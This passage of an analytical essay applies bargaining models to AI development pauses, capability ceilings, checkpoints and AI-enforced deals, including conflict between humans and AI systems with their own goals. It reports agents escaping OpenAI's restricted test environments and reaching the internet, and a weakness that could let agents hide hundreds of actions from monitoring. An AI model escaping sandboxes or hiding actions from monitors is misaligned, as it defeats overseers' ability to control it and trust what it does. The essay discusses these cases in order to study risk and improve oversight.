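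The table applies these delays to the one-year rise, assuming that the whole rising side stops for the full delay and never catches up. For the waiting periods, it uses Anthropic's average of 66 days between models that beat the company's previous best score, and assumes that no one works on the next model during the wait. Both assumptions exaggerate the effect.

| Delay | Time the rise takes | Value of the multi-period test (war above 0.25) |
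|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 0.339 |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause | 12.4 months | 0.338 |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 13.4 months | 0.336 |
| 14-day wait after each model | 14.5 months | 0.333 |
| 60-day wait after each model | 23 months | 0.314 |
| One extra year | 24 months | 0.312 |
| 90-day wait after each model | 28 months | 0.302 |
| Two extra years | 36 months | 0.286 |
| Three and a half extra years | 54 months | just under 0.25 |

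Changing the prediction would take about thirty consecutive delays as long as Anthropic's. A waiting period alone would have to last more than seven months after each model, and a developer could avoid some of the waiting by training fewer, larger models.

Anthropic's actual delay is also only partial. Smaller research projects are continuing and will offset part of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

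So far, these delays are small compared with the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. If the faster pace lasts, a rise that would have taken two years would take just over one, and a six-week delay would restore only about an eighth of the lost time. Developers have also kept releasing models since Amodei's first essay, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Between two states, a pause has a larger effect if only the leader pauses, because the other state catches up. Six weeks of growth at 14 points a year is 1.6 points, about a third of the American lead over China after Kimi K3 appeared in July. Losing that much of the lead would slow the shift towards the United States, but it is also why American companies hesitate to pause alone.

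The security work done during the pauses may have helped more than the delay itself. During its 11-day pause, OpenAI let AI agents attack its restricted research environments. The agents escaped from some of them, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses. Better defences reduce the chance that AI systems would win a conflict. In the example, lowering their eventual power from 0.70 to 0.60 would help as much as adding three and a half years.

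Amodei also thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities, which include better monitoring, research into how models work internally, and tests that models can't easily evade.

### Speed limits and ceilings

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. A speed limit gives humans more time, but the final balance of power may be the same. A ceiling on capability could prevent the shift altogether. If the rising side's power starts at one third and can never exceed 0.58, the multi-period test doesn't predict war, however fast that power grows. The ceiling would have to be much lower if the rising side made every offer.

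A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In the bargaining models, the effect of such a limit depends on whether AI systems would reach it before or after most of the power had shifted, so a limit far above human ability could come too late to prevent the shift.

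A ceiling also requires a precise measure of capability. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, power rises from one third to 0.58 over about 10 index points if the steepness k is 0.1, but over only 1 point if k is 1. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 was 6.5 points wide, so on the steeper curve a regulator could not tell from the index whether a model was safely below the ceiling or well past it.

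Amodei's proposal includes checkpoints. Once a model reached a certain capability level, its developer could not advance or deploy it until they showed that it had specific safety properties. A checkpoint lasts as long as the safety work takes, rather than a fixed time. If that work took years, the delay could be long enough to change the prediction, provided the rules applied to every developer that could reach the same level.

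### Smaller releases

Dividing growth into smaller releases doesn't change the multi-period test, for the same reason that dividing the year into shorter periods doesn't. The declining side in the example will still face a power of 0.70 after a year.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) suggests that gradual change is safer. Leventoğlu and Slantchev write that a shift in power causes war only if the sides cannot negotiate before it is complete, because otherwise the rising side can take small concessions one at a time. They rely on Fearon's territory game, so their point doesn't carry over to power that grows through research regardless of what the sides agree.

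Smaller releases can still help when the sides don't know how capability turns into power. If k is 0.1, a typical record-setting release raises the developer's power by at most 6 percentage points, while one that adds a year's growth at once raises it by up to 34. After a small release, the government can watch what the new model does, estimate how steeply power rises with capability, and strengthen its defences before the next release.

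Smaller public releases help only if the government can respond between them. If it needs six months to respond and releases are monthly, it has to deal with six at once. Smaller releases also do little about AI systems with goals of their own, because such systems could act while still inside the laboratory. To address that risk, developers would have to raise capability in smaller steps during training and test the model after each one.

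### Responding sooner

A faster response changes the test only if it changes the balance of power or the cost of war. If a government can only attack sooner, it has better odds when it fights, so preventive war becomes more attractive. To avoid this, the response has to offer an alternative to attacking, such as restricting the rising side's growth.

The next table combines the two remedies. It assumes the declining side can restrict the one-year rise without a war, and shows the latest time the restriction can take effect for the multi-period test to no longer predict war.

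| Effect on the growth of power | Latest time it can take effect |
|---|---|
| Slows it to a half or a quarter of its speed | too late even on the first day |
| Slows it to a fifth | 7 weeks |
| Slows it to a tenth | 7 months |
| Stops it for good | almost 9 months |

A regulator that acted as quickly as Italy's did over ChatGPT could meet the seven-week deadline. A government that first heard of the problem after 84 days, as Australia's did, would need a much stronger measure. Even a very fast response achieves little if it only halves the growth rate.

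The declining side also has to be confident now that it will act later. If officials expect their successors to do nothing, they may prefer to fight while they can. A law that already gives a regulator the necessary powers makes later action more likely, and the two sides can agree in advance on what would trigger that action. The trigger might be a capability score, a certain amount of computing power or an escape from a test environment.

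A trigger depends on the monitoring behind it. In October, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. An AI system that could do this might avoid setting off the trigger.

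Automatic responses also carry a risk of mistakes. Goldstein warns that fast decisions by AI systems could force humans to decide quickly too, and that people make more errors when they hurry. Suppose an automatic military response has a 1 percent chance each year of starting a war by mistake. With the usual values, that risk reduces the two sides' bargaining surplus by a fifth. A 5 percent chance each year reduces it by more than half. A false alarm that only pauses a training run does far less damage, so it makes more sense to automate restrictions than attacks.

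Permanent channels, such as the one the United States and China announced in September, shorten the time needed to report an incident or ask about it, but not the time a government needs to decide what to do. AI negotiators could speed up that decision by working out possible deals in advance, though final approval would still take time.

### Could AI systems enforce a deal?

AI systems might also make promises between states enforceable, which no negotiator can do. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes anyone who breaks them. Rival powers trust no comparable institution with enough force to bind them, so each keeps its own weapons rather than disarm first and depend on the goodwill of the others.

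In principle, an AI system that controlled weapons could follow the same rules indefinitely, which a human institution can't guarantee. Rival states could let their AI systems negotiate a settlement that reflected their current strength, then hand their weapons to a jointly trained system that enforced it. If that system could guarantee the declining side's share forever, later changes in the states' own strength wouldn't matter, and the commitment problem would disappear.

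This can work only if the AI systems can construct such a deal and the humans trust them. Both could fail because AI systems are hard to verify. Inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, doesn't reveal how it will behave. One side could secretly sabotage a jointly trained system, and any tool for checking that system would need checking too. The states might accept some remaining risk if the alternative were war, but nobody knows whether they could build enough trust before one of them won.

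Another objection is that AI raises the stakes before it solves the problem. As the possible loss grows, a state may find the risk intolerable and attack before any enforcer exists. To prevent this, AI would have to improve cooperation faster than it increases the danger, and there is little evidence yet on whether it will.

The handover itself would shift power, but small steps should help. If each side gave up a few weapons at a time, and continued only if the other did the same, power would shift only as the sides carried out the deal. Either could stop if the other cheated. Such a handover is much closer to Fearon's game than ordinary growth in AI capability is.

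All of this applies better to two states than to humans and AI systems with their own goals, a case where the proposed enforcer could be on one side of the dispute. Even a loyal enforcer might make an unjust settlement permanent, because the terms would depend on who held power when the sides agreed.

### Why would anyone believe a promise to slow down?

The commitment problem may also apply to promises to slow down. If the rising side can't credibly promise to share its future benefits, it may not be able to credibly promise future restraint either. Chadefaux's answer is that the rising side should give up power now, so that it doesn't have to be trusted later. That works well for battleships, because a navy that has scrapped them needs years to build new ones and train their crews.

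A training pause is much easier to reverse. The developer keeps its chips, data and staff, and can restart at any time. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, and told the public 22 days later, on 23 October. Dismantling data centres would be a more lasting concession, but much more expensive.

The faster power can shift, the sooner others must detect a broken promise. In the one-year example, a developer that secretly resumed its growth would gain about 2 percentage points of power in 22 days. If k were 1, power could rise by 30 points in a month, and a check a few weeks late might be useless.

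Law can provide some of the missing commitment between a government and a developer. Amodei argues that only legislation can ensure wide compliance, and he wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's and the freedom to publish most of what they find. Access can still leave a developer's claims unverified. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings.

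A company's own restraint is less convincing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's strategy of building leading models while encouraging others to be more careful, because Anthropic's progress also pushes them to go faster. Amodei called the six-week delay a significant concession, but Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 percent on the day he announced it. The rise may have had other causes, but it gives little sign that investors expected the delay to be costly.

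Two states have no common court, and Amodei accepts that an agreement with China would have to deal with secret violations. The coal and steel community that France, West Germany and four other countries founded in 1951 is a partial model. Its authority could impose fines but had no force of its own. Chadefaux argues that monitoring was still useful because it would give early warning if one country began using its coal and steel industries to rearm. For AI, inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use more easily than they could detect a better algorithm.

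If promises still can't be believed, threats might work instead. Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that a side can prevent an attack by threatening to make war costly, as well as by promising benefits. In the running example, the test no longer predicts war if the cost of war increases from 20 percent to just over 25 percent of what is in dispute, even if one side's growth still takes only a year.

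But a threat to fight a long and destructive war also needs to be credible. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, both sides want to make peace as soon as possible once fighting starts, so neither believes that the other will fight for long. Each side therefore expects to lose little by launching a surprise attack. Automatic retaliation would make the threat more believable, but it would also lead to more wars by mistake.

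Trade could have a similar effect without a threat. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with humans and have more to lose from a war. For this to work in the example, trade would have to add about 7 percent to the yearly benefits, and war would have to end that trade permanently. Trade would stop protecting humans once AI systems no longer needed anything humans could sell them.
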